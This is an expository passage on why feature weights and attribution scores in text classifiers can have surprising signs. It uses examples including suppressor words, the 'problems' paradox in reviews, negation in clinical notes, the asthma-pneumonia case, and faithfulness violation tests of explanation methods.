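*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses brain recordings to illustrate the first problem. One channel picks up a signal of interest mixed with a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel picks up only the disturbance.

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

Subtracting x2 from x1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are +1 for x1 and −1 for x2. The two weights are equal in magnitude, even though x2 contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor.

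Words can play the same role. Suppose some reviewers exaggerate. Whether or not they liked the product, they write "amazing" one more time than other reviewers would and also write "literally". The table shows the four kinds of review, which we assume are equally common.

| Reviewer | Opinion | "amazing" | "literally" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | favourable | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| plain | unfavourable | 0 | 0 | −1 |
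| exaggerating | favourable | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| exaggerating | unfavourable | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A review with one "amazing" could be favourable or unfavourable, so that word alone is not enough to classify it. Weights of +2 for "amazing" and −2 for "literally", with a bias of −1, classify every review correctly. The minus sign on "literally" correctly describes the word's effect in the model, since deleting it from the last review raises the margin from −1 to +1 and changes the prediction to positive. But "literally" is equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, so the minus sign does not mean that the word is more common in unfavourable ones.

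A suppressor's weight can have either sign. If "literally" instead marked reserved reviewers, who write "amazing" once less than others, its weight would be positive. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula. If x1 is a × signal + b × noise and x2 is d × noise, the best weight for x2 is −b / (a × d). The weight is largest when the noise is faint in x2, because the model has to amplify it before subtracting. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the suppressor has twice the weight of the informative input. Its correlation with the class is only 0.04, but adding it raises the correlation between the model's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

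The same mechanism can make a harmful-looking input seem protective. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose rises by 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten and by 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some random variation. The breakfast has no connection with who has diabetes. With 15% of patients diabetic, the best prediction is a logistic regression:

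log odds of diabetes ≈ 0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrate − 109)

Carbohydrate has a weight of −0.16. For a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate but only 0.2% after one with 90 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading. The negative weight is therefore correct for predicting diabetes, even though eating more carbohydrate would not protect anyone from it.

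The scores of inputs that carry information can also change sign. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, a high body mass index is associated with a higher risk of diabetes when considered alone. But its Shapley values are mostly negative when the explanation also includes two blood sugar measurements, which body mass affects. Similarly, a mildly favourable word could get a negative weight if stronger words already account for the praise that usually comes with it.

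*Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) gives an example from real text in which logistic regressions predict where Twitter users live. Location and gender are related in the data, and the weights of gender-linked words shrink greatly when training controls for gender. Both sets of weights are correct for their respective models.

### Turning weights into patterns

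Haufe and colleagues propose converting weights into what they call patterns. A weight shows how to combine the inputs to recover the class, while a pattern shows how the class appears in each input. The conversion multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. For a model with one output this gives, up to a positive constant,

pattern of a word = covariance of its count with the class margin

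In the table of reviews, the margin averages zero, so the covariance between a word's count and the margin is the average of their products. This is (1 + 0 + 2 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 for "amazing" and (0 + 0 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0 for "literally". The pattern correctly shows that only "amazing" is associated with favourable reviews.

Weights and patterns are interchangeable only if the inputs are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say hardly ever happens in brain data. It is just as unlikely in text, because words from the same topic or phrase tend to occur together.

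The weight is still needed to explain why the model made a particular prediction. "Literally" has a pattern of zero but a removal effect of −2, and it decides the prediction in the exaggerator's unfavourable review. The pattern is useful for finding out whether reviews with "literally" tend to be negative, though counting them would also work. For linear models fitted by ordinary least squares, Haufe and colleagues note that replacing the model's output with the true class gives the same pattern, so the model adds nothing to a comparison of each word with the labels.

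### Explanation methods and suppressors

Explanations computed after training mostly behave like weights. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that common methods give in a problem with two inputs. Only the first input depends on the class, but the noise in the two inputs is correlated, so the best linear classifier uses both.

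| Method | Score of the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME, integrated gradients | not zero |
| SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values | not zero |
| Loss of accuracy when an input is removed or shuffled | not zero |
| Smallest change to the inputs that reverses the decision | includes the suppressor |
| Pattern | zero |
| Average output at each value of the input | zero |
| Shapley values for shares of explained variance, from a single model | zero |

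The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all use correlations in the training data, but using correlations is not always enough. A version of SHAP that allows for correlated inputs still gives the suppressor a nonzero score, which then also depends on the value of the other input. Keeping only the highest-scoring inputs does not help either, since a suppressor can have the largest weight.

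Wilming and colleagues count a non-zero score for a suppressor word as an error because they define an important input as one statistically associated with the class. If importance instead means the effect of removing a word from the input, the same score is correct and a zero would be wrong. Their formulas are valid under either definition and imply that a deletion test cannot identify a word as a suppressor, because the model does use it.

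Martin and Haufe's own remedy changes how Shapley values treat the other inputs. It calculates what would happen if someone had set their values from outside, instead of just observing them. Carbohydrate then gets a score of zero. But the calculation requires two fitted models for every pairing of an input with a set of other inputs. It also requires a diagram of which inputs cause which, and nobody has one for a vocabulary of thousands of words.

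Suppressors also look the same as shortcuts, which are inputs that predict the class in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a logistic regression on film reviews that gives large positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also to "animated" and "spielberg". The last two are shortcuts. They are more common in the favourable reviews but express no opinion, so they would mislead the classifier about a bad Spielberg film.

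*Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model that has learned to cancel noise does not necessarily get worse when the suppressor is missing. The invented classifier, for example, is still right about every plain reviewer, though none of them writes "literally". The paper also notes that feature scores alone are not enough to tell a suppressor from a shortcut. Comparing how often a word occurs in each class would separate the two here, since "spielberg" is more common in one class and "literally" is equally common in both.

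### Patterns for non-linear models

An input's covariance with the output is less useful for a non-linear model, where the input can matter in opposite ways in different cases and show no overall association. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, therefore calculate patterns locally. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around the example to be explained, as LIME does. It then measures how each input varies with the linear model's output across training examples, giving more weight to those near the example being explained.

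They demonstrate it with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d:

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

The class is positive if s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of (x1 − x3) × (x2 + x3), so it needs x3 to remove the disturbance from both other inputs. LIME, the gradient and a version of SHAP gave x3 substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

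This happens because the local weights always satisfy w1 − w2 + w3 = 0. The covariance of x3 with the local model's output is the variance of d times that sum, so it is also zero. But this calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs would hardly be correlated, and the pattern would revert to the weights. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood small enough for a linear model to fit but large enough to preserve the correlations.

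Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on artificial images where they knew which pixels mattered. It clearly did better than the other methods in most of the non-linear tasks. The exception was a task with shifted and rotated shapes on correlated noise. There it still beat the other explanation methods, but it did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the classifier, and sometimes did worse. On brain scans with artificial lesions, its highlights matched the lesions better than LIME's did.

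These results provide little evidence about signed word scores. The tests used only images, and they discarded each score's sign before comparing its size with the correct regions. PatternLocal also needs training examples similar to the one it explains, with inputs that correspond from one example to the next. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that user-generated content may not meet these requirements. The fifth word of one review doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another, so text would need a representation such as word counts, which loses word order.

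### Why "problems" predicts favourable reviews

A word's weight can have a surprising sign even without a suppressor. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained a separate logistic regression classifier on Amazon reviews from each of five product categories: automotive, electronics, pet supplies, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors. The inputs were single words, weighted by how rare they are. Each classifier was trained on 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five, and reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 on another 10,000 reviews from the same category.

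"Problems" was among the words that most strongly predicted a favourable review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" predicted an unfavourable review, because people expect a product to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. "Minutes" had a positive weight in the classifier for automotive products, which buyers install "in minutes", and a negative weight in the one for pet products, where reviewers complain that something "broke within minutes". Both signs match the reviews, although a reader comparing the two classifiers might suspect an error in one of them.

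To see how the sign arises, suppose that 1,000 reviews contain "problems" and that reviews without the word are evenly split between the classes.

| Phrase | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| no problems | 540 | 60 |
| problems with | 60 | 340 |
| total | 600 | 400 |

A logistic regression whose only input is the word "problems" gives that word a weight of ln(600/400), or about +0.41. If we add a second input for the phrase "no problems", the weight of "problems" becomes ln(60/340), or about −1.73, and the phrase gets +3.93. Both models are correct. The weight of "problems" is positive in the first model because it includes the effect of "no problems", which has its own weight in the second.

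Qu and colleagues removed stop words (very common words that many text classifiers ignore) from the Amazon data, which probably strengthened this effect. Standard lists of stop words include "no" and "not", so "no problems" may have reached the classifiers as just "problems".

In Qu and colleagues' classifiers, context affects the training data but doesn't change how the model scores a word. "No" changes what a reviewer means by "problems", which affects how often the word appears in five-star reviews. Training turns those frequencies into a single weight, which the model uses in every review. In the invented single-word model, "problems" adds 0.41 to the margin even in a review that complains of "problems with the motor", although 85% of reviews with that phrase are unfavourable. But DistilBERT responded to "bad" differently after "not", so context did change its calculation.

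(Common software also scales each review's inputs to a fixed overall size by default. If Qu and colleagues kept that setting, deleting a word would slightly enlarge the terms of the others, but no word could reverse the sign of another's term.)

A surprising sign therefore doesn't prove that a model is non-linear. Chrysostomou suggested that complex non-linear relationships explain the negative score of "withdrawal" in the drug-reaction classifier. But if most tweets with that word had contained the phrase "no withdrawal symptoms", a purely additive classifier would also have given the word a negative score. Checking whether the word's effect changes from text to text would help distinguish the two explanations.

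### What helped people understand the signs

To find such words automatically, Qu and colleagues took the 200 words with the highest weights and the 200 with the lowest in each category. They then used the language model BART to estimate how likely each word was to be positive in reviews of that kind of product. A word looked paradoxical if it had a large positive weight but a probability below 0.2, or a large negative weight but a probability above 0.8. Words with probabilities in between were unclear, whatever the sign of their weight.

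To check BART's estimates, the researchers had five people judge each of 600 words as positive, negative or unsure. These judgements correlated with BART's at 0.91. BART's estimates could therefore stand in for an average reader's expectations, at least for single words in product reviews.

The main experiment used other words that were paradoxical or unclear, and only those whose removal made a classifier significantly less accurate. The 300 participants were divided equally among six conditions, and each judged four words, two from each end of the classifier's list. They decided whether a word predicted favourable or unfavourable reviews, described situations in which people would use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group saw only the word. The others saw one or two of the following:

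- 25 favourable and 25 unfavourable reviews containing the word
- up to five typical phrases for each class, each with three sample reviews
- a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were favourable and unfavourable

To find the phrases, a program started from the word and added neighbouring words until BART predicted the sentiment with more than 80% confidence. The program then chose phrases that were common and differed in meaning.

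People who saw only the word chose the right direction 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Only 25% of the time did they both choose the right direction and accept the word as strong evidence. The table shows which displays led to a statistically significant improvement.

| Display | Direction | Direction and use as evidence | Valid situations described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | no | yes | yes |
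| Phrases | yes | no (p = 0.056) | yes |
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Reviews and pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Phrases and pie chart | yes | yes | yes |

The pie chart showed people the answer but not the reason for it. Compared with people who had no display, those who saw only the chart judged the words more accurately and did not take significantly longer to decide on the direction, but they did not find the system significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Combining the chart with reviews or phrases improved all three ratings. None of the displays made people significantly more confident, and their confidence stayed near the middle of the scale.

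Many participants could work out the reason for a word's sign once they had seen how reviewers used it. One noted that "lasted" implies that a product has stopped working, and another that "star" in the singular is less likely to be praise than "five stars".

The researchers chose words they expected to be confusing, so the 50% does not mean that people misread half of all word scores. A correct answer was one that matched the sign of the classifier's weight. The pie chart could help people answer correctly only because the weight and the class counts pointed to the same class for most of these words.

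These displays would not be enough to explain a suppressor's weight. The pie chart for "literally" would be evenly split, and its phrases could look much the same in both classes. To understand why its weight is negative, a reader would also need to know how exaggerating reviewers use "amazing".

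## Word scores in clinical text

Clinical notes often mention symptoms that the patient does not have, as in "denies chest pain" or "no evidence of bleeding". A classifier that scores single words therefore has the same trouble with these phrases as with "no problems" in product reviews. Hospital records also have a problem that reviews don't, because doctors give the most care to the patients they worry about most. If that care works, a dangerous condition can look protective.

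### Findings that a note records as absent

*Evaluation of Doc'EDS* (2022), which tested a search engine for French medical documents, found that 11.7% of the clinical concepts in them were negated. Another 4.6% were hypothetical, and fewer than 0.5% concerned the patient's family. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* (2023) found that about 15% of the words in 6,000 radiology reports belonged to negative or speculative statements that did not concern an abnormal finding.

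Most negations in clinical text use one of a few expressions. *Negated bio-events* describes a set of 40 medical documents in which "no" accounted for 49% of negations, "denies" or "denied" for 21%, "not" for 13% and "without" for 10%. A classifier that drops "no" and "not" as stop words would lose the cue in 62% of these negations. Radiologists also negate with symbols, as in "(−) metastasis". Software that strips punctuation would reduce this to "metastasis".

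One remedy is to detect negation first and give "chest pain" and "absent chest pain" separate weights. NegEx, an early program that does this detection, uses lists of trigger phrases. According to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, 84.5% of the findings that NegEx marked as negated in discharge summaries were in fact negated (its precision), and it caught 82.4% of the negated findings. Its precision averaged 97% on ten other kinds of clinical text, but on pathology reports it ranged from 84% down to 19%, depending on the section. When precision is as low as 19%, many findings that the patient did have would get the weight meant for absent ones.

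Neural models can learn negation without a separate detector, but a given model may not have. Zhou and colleagues tested open-weight language models on general knowledge and found that adding "not" often shifted their answers in the right direction, but not far enough. Clinical researchers now treat negation as one part of a finding's assertion status, which also covers whether the finding is uncertain or otherwise qualified. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) presents models for detecting this status, and *ClinicalBench* (2026) stress-tests question answering over hospital records with retrieval that takes the status into account.

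Even a model that handles negation perfectly can give a denied symptom a score with a surprising sign. A note can report a symptom, deny it or omit it, and the omission is also informative. Suppose a classifier must predict heart attacks from these 1,000 invented notes.

| Note | Patients | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| "chest pain" | 100 | 30 |
| "denies chest pain" | 300 | 15 |
| no mention | 600 | 6 |

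Patients who deny chest pain have fewer heart attacks than those who report it, but more than those whose notes never mention it, perhaps because doctors ask mainly when they already suspect a heart problem. A model that fits these rates exactly has a margin of −0.85 when the patient reports chest pain, −2.94 when the patient denies it, and −4.60 when the note doesn't mention it. Deleting "denies" raises the margin by about 2.1, so "denies" gets a minus sign. Deleting the whole phrase lowers the margin by about 1.7, so "denies chest pain" gets a plus sign, even though it records that the patient had no chest pain. Both signs are correct for the comparisons they are based on, but a clinician could easily mistake the plus sign for an error.

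*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) found a similar effect of missing information in the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with no recorded level of blood urea nitrogen, a substance that can rise with kidney damage or heart failure. The researchers suggested that this was because doctors typically don't order the test for patients who appear healthy.

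### Why asthma predicted survival

Researchers first noticed a much more dangerous sign in the same records in the mid-1990s, during a large project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to let hospitals admit patients at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the project's systems learned rules that people could read, including one that assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma.

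The pattern behind the rule was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, they would have been at much higher risk.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% without it, that 95% of them receive it, and that 11% of other patients die. The overall death rate of asthmatic patients is then 6%, and a logistic regression with asthma as its only input gives asthma a weight of about −0.66. If a hospital acted on the rule and took the minus sign as a reason to send asthmatic patients home, they would lose the care that had kept their death rate low, and the rate would rise from 6% towards 25%.

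The negative weight for asthma correctly describes both the model, in which asthma lowers the margin for death, and the data, in which asthma was associated with survival. By contrast, the suppressor "literally" had a negative weight although the word had no association with the class. The association between asthma and survival held only while doctors treated asthmatic patients as high-risk, and the model was meant to help decide whom to treat that way.

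The project's neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks too, but worried that they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

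This worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843), and its curves were easy to inspect. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds heart disease. Nobody had noticed the reversals for chest pain and heart disease in the 1990s because the rule-based system had not learned rules about them.

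Whether such a sign needs correcting depends on what the model is for. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the minus sign on asthma. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, called the pneumonia model good for health insurers but said it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The pneumonia models used 46 recorded features, such as age and temperature, rather than the words in notes. The repair would be harder with text, because a note about an asthmatic patient may also contain "inhaler", "wheezing" and the names of asthma drugs. Setting the weight of "asthma" to zero would not change the weights of those words, which could carry the same pattern. Retraining the classifier without "asthma" could make things worse, because the related words would take over some of its weight. Zero may also be the wrong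 value. In the invented example, a model that ignored asthma would estimate these patients' risk at about 11%, the same as everyone else's, when their risk at home would be 25%.

### Attention over long notes

Hospital notes are also much longer than most of the texts discussed so far. In the data that Wiegreffe and Pinter used, film reviews averaged 179 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while discharge summaries for one of the medical tasks averaged 2,188. Attention seems useful here because it might point a busy reader to the few words that matter.

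Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, tested this idea on the neural classifiers of the time. Three tasks used MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days, whether the patient would die within a year, and which of 25 conditions the patient had. The other tasks concerned complications after hip and knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. Average input length ranged from about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens.

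Attention made the recurrent classifiers much more accurate. Its effect on AUC appears below, next to the results of logistic regression on word counts.

| Task | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent, attention | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
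| 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The attention classifiers only matched the performance of logistic regression, the one model here in which a word's sign always gives the direction of its effect. For these tasks, a hospital that cared about signs could have used the simpler logistic regression with almost no loss in performance.

Jain and colleagues then compared each word's attention weight with a gradient-based measure of its importance. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two measures order all the words identically and 0 when there is no relation. For the recurrent classifiers, tau averaged between 0.24 and 0.49. Ignoring ties, the two measures therefore agreed on which word mattered more in about 62% to 75% of word pairs. The correlation was statistically significant for every patient, but that is a weak result for texts this long, since with 3,900 tokens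 even a tau of 0.03 would be significant. Tau was higher, from 0.55 to 0.89, with a simpler encoder that handles each word separately.

The researchers also replaced the attention weights with weights from a logistic regression. They took each word's log odds, dropped the sign and passed the results through a softmax. In classifiers that were already trained, this changed the AUC only a little on most tasks. The AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for death within a year and from 0.86 to 0.81 for the 25 conditions, but rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for knee surgery. Classifiers trained with the substitute weights from the start did about as well as ordinary ones. In one note, the substitution moved the attention to different words but changed the output only from 0.798 to 0.800.

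Because the signs had been removed, a word with log odds of −2 got as much attention as one with +2. The direction of each word's effect still had to come from its hidden vector and the output layer, as in any attention classifier. The result is therefore evidence that the same prediction can come with quite different highlights, but it does not test whether the linear model's signs would suit the neural model.

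The length of the notes may also help explain why the swap did so little damage. A softmax gives a word with log odds of 3 about twenty times the weight of a neutral word, but in a note with 3,899 neutral words, that word still gets only 0.5% of the total weight. If most words in a note are close to neutral, the substitute weights are close to equal attention for every word.

Classifiers that give every word equal attention do fairly well on some notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained recurrent classifiers with equal attention on two other MIMIC tasks, and the F1 score fell from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia and from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes. They also tried different attention weights in a simple network that looks at one word at a time. For anemia, weights borrowed from the recurrent classifier gave an F1 of 0.931, and weights from a model trained to attend to different words gave 0.932.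 A reader could have been shown either set as highlights on the same discharge summary, and the two had almost the same F1. For diabetes, the borrowed weights gave 0.753 and the other set gave 0.503.

Signs added to the highlights would also be easy to misread in the anemia task, where every patient has anemia. The negative class is acute anemia and the positive class is chronic anemia, so a minus sign on "bleeding" would mean that the word points to the acute form. A clinician who saw the sign without the class names would probably think it meant that bleeding counts against anemia.

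A long record can also contain contradictory statements from different days. For the readmission task, the classifier received all the notes from a patient's admission until discharge or transfer from intensive care. A patient may report chest pain on the first day and deny it on the third, so the score for "pain" may need a different sign in each place. A display that adds up a word's scores over the whole record would hide this difference.

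### How annotators label tweets about drug reactions

The classifier that gave "withdrawal" a negative score classified tweets, not hospital notes. In tweets, patients write about their own medicines in a sentence or two, often with irony. One tweet in *Analysis of the effect of sentiment analysis on extracting adverse drug reactions* describes feeling like a zombie before a work call as a "perfect combination". Detecting negation does not help much with such language. Adding another negation feature to a system that already had one only changed its F1 score for finding reactions in tweets from 66.9 to 66.8 out of 100.

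The labels are also less certain. In *Data, tools and resources for mining social media drug chatter*, Sarker and Gonzalez (2016) describe how annotators labeled tweets for mentions of adverse reactions. Tweets had at most 140 characters, so the annotators often could not tell a personal experience from a general remark, and some users were just repeating the side effects listed in television commercials. In many cases the annotators found it hard to say whether a condition was a reaction to the drug or the reason for taking it, and the word "sick" raises the same doubt.

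The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because reactions are rare, even a kappa this high can leave many disagreements about which tweets contain them. If two annotators each marked 10% of the tweets as reactions, a kappa of 0.74 would mean that each rejected nearly a quarter of the tweets the other had marked. The sign of a borderline word's score can depend on how the annotators settled these disagreements.

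Withdrawal is a borderline case because the symptoms come from stopping a drug rather than taking it, and projects have treated it in opposite ways. The US National Library of Medicine's *Annotation Guidelines TAC 2017 Adverse Drug Reaction Extraction from Drug Labels* (2017) tell annotators not to mark withdrawal symptoms, on the grounds that the drug does not cause them. But these rules are for the printed information that comes with medicines.

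In tweets, by contrast, annotators seem to have counted withdrawal problems as adverse reactions. CodaLab's *SMM4H'19* (2019), the page of a competition that Sarker, Gonzalez and others organised, includes a sample of annotated tweets, one of which has the phrase "difficult to come off" labelled as an adverse reaction. In the tweet about Effexor mentioned earlier, "withdrawals" also counted as a reaction. The practice of drug regulators is consistent with this. *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports* (2026) identified withdrawal reactions in the American and European drug-safety databases by standard terms such as "drug withdrawal syndrome".

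If annotators generally followed the practice in these tweets, "withdrawal" should indicate the positive class, and Chrysostomou was right to find its negative score odd. If they instead followed the rule for drug labels, a tweet that complained only of withdrawal would be negative, and the negative score would be expected. Two examples make the first possibility more likely, but they do not establish what the annotators of Chrysostomou's tweets generally did.

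"Withdrawal" also has other medical uses. The 2026 study of safety reports excluded "alcohol withdrawal syndrome", "abnormal withdrawal bleeding" and "thought withdrawal", a psychiatric symptom, as unrelated clinical concepts. The most direct check would be to count how many tweets with "withdrawal" carry each label, but that may no longer be possible for the whole collection. Wiegreffe and Pinter left the drug-reaction task out of their experiments because some of the original tweets had disappeared.

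## Testing signs by deleting words

One can check a sign against the model without labels by deleting the word from any text that contains it, rerunning the classifier and seeing which way the prediction moves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turned this check into a standard test and applied it to nine explanation methods. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, raw attention weights failed in 31% of cases, while attention multiplied by its gradient failed in 2%.

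### The violation test

For each text, the test takes the word with the largest score, ignoring the sign. It then removes that word and measures the change in the model's confidence, meaning the probability of the class that the model originally predicted:

change = confidence with the word − confidence without it

A text counts as a violation if the word's score and the change in confidence have opposite signs. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative with a confidence of 0.80, and the top word is "service", with a score of +0.4. If deleting "service" raises the confidence to 0.88, the change is 0.80 − 0.88 = −0.08, so the score's plus sign was wrong.

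A plus sign here means that a word supports the predicted class, which may be the negative class. With two classes, the test amounts to comparing the word's score with the effect of removing the word, as long as both refer to the same class.

Liu and colleagues used nine datasets covering six tasks: sentiment, news topics, paraphrases, inference between sentences, questions about a text and questions about images. The text classifiers combined a recurrent or convolutional encoder with one of two kinds of attention. Four other models answered questions about images, and two of them were the only transformers in the study. For these four models, the top-scored item could be a region of the image.

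The researchers removed words in three ways and averaged the results. They deleted the word, set its attention weight to zero, or replaced it with a mask token. These methods can give the same word different signs, as deletion and a placeholder did for "decent" in the review "excellent decent", and averaging hides these differences.

### How often the signs were wrong

The table shows the share of violations for attention weights alone and for three ways of combining them with the gradient. The gradient gives a direction, which attention weights lack.

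| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Attention weights are never negative, so the test treats every highlighted word as support for the prediction. One Yelp review contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model labelled the review negative, but the attention weights for both phrases had the same sign.

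The last two rows show that the gradient helps in two ways. Multiplying attention by the gradient's sign leaves the size of each score unchanged, so the test still picks the word with the most attention. Getting that word's direction from the gradient cuts the violations on Yelp from 31% to 16%.

Multiplying each word's attention by the size of its gradient keeps every score positive but can change which word scores highest. Violations fall to 15%, so the words chosen this way support the prediction more often than the words with the most attention do. Multiplying by the gradient itself gives scores of the same size, and so the same top word, but keeps the gradient's sign. For these words, using that sign was wrong only 2% of the time, compared with 15% for assuming a positive sign.

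Results were much worse for the two transformers. The next table gives averages over datasets and models.

| Method | Other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, combined over all layers | – | 21.2% |

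A good result for integrated gradients on one model is weak evidence that its signs will be reliable on another. On the transformers, its signs were only slightly better than random. Among the other models, its violation rate ranged from 4% for BUTD, which answers questions about images, to 23% for a convolutional text classifier.

Liu and colleagues suspected that depth caused the violations, so they varied the number of layers in their text classifiers on Yelp and on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. Violations rose with the number of layers for almost every method. For methods that use gradients, this may be because a gradient predicts the effect of removing a whole word less well in a deeper non-linear network. The task may also have contributed to the transformers' high violation rates, but it cannot fully explain them, because BUTD had few violations on the same task.

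### Why tests of ranking miss wrong signs

Most deletion tests remove the highest-scored words and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls, or keep only those words and measure how much of it remains. These tests use the order of the scores and ignore where zero lies. Suppose "excellent", "decent" and "boring" have scores of +2, +0.5 and −1. Subtracting 3 from each gives −1, −2.5 and −4. All three scores are now negative, but a test that deletes words from the highest score down gives the same result. A test that ranks words by the absolute value of their scores gives the same result if every sign is reversed.

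Deleting several words together can also hide a wrong sign on one of them. A measure called comprehensiveness averages the fall in confidence after removing the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. In a 100-word review, even the smallest of these deletions removes five words. If the top word opposes the prediction and the next four support it, confidence will probably still fall. Liu and colleagues found that when the top word had the wrong sign, lower-ranked words often had the right one.

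For one of the transformers, results on four standard measures were nearly the same across texts with different rates of violation. On average over the two transformers, raw attention did better than attention times gradient on a test of how quickly accuracy falls as words are deleted, despite having far more violations.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compared eight measures of this kind. Six check whether the prediction changes when the top words are disturbed, or stays the same when the other words are disturbed. Only the other two compare the scores with signed changes in the output.

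One of these two, called infidelity, uses the scores to predict how much the output will change after a disturbance, then squares the difference between the predicted and actual changes. It would detect both manipulations above. The other, faithfulness correlation, removes random, equal-sized groups of words and correlates the sum of each group's scores with the fall in the output. Reversing the sign of every score would reverse the sign of this correlation. But subtracting 3 from every score lowers every group's sum by the same amount, so the correlation stays the same even if every positive score becomes negative.

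### What Lin-TaSc's deletion results measure

Lin-TaSc did very well in ranking tests. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by attention times gradient and deleted them in that order until the predicted class changed. The table gives the average share of words they had to delete.

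| Dataset | Without Lin-TaSc | With Lin-TaSc |
|---|---|---|
| SST film-review sentences | 33% | 23% |
| IMDB film reviews | 17% | 7% |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 77% | 34% |
| AG News | 46% | 31% |
| MIMIC anemia notes | 10% | 2% |

The number of words fell from about 220 to 44 for the long anemia notes. Deleting just the top word changed the prediction for 10.3% of the drug tweets with Lin-TaSc and 6.0% without it.

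Reversing the signs of every u and of the output weights changes neither the predictions nor the products of attention and gradient. All the figures in the table would stay the same, so they are not evidence about the sign of u.

Better rankings may not explain all of the improvement either. The two columns describe different classifiers, and predictions are easier to overturn when a classifier relies on only a few words. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that other explanation methods also usually needed fewer deletions when the classifier used Lin-TaSc or one of its variants, which is consistent with this. Deleting words in random order from both classifiers' inputs would show how much easier one classifier's predictions are to overturn than the other's.

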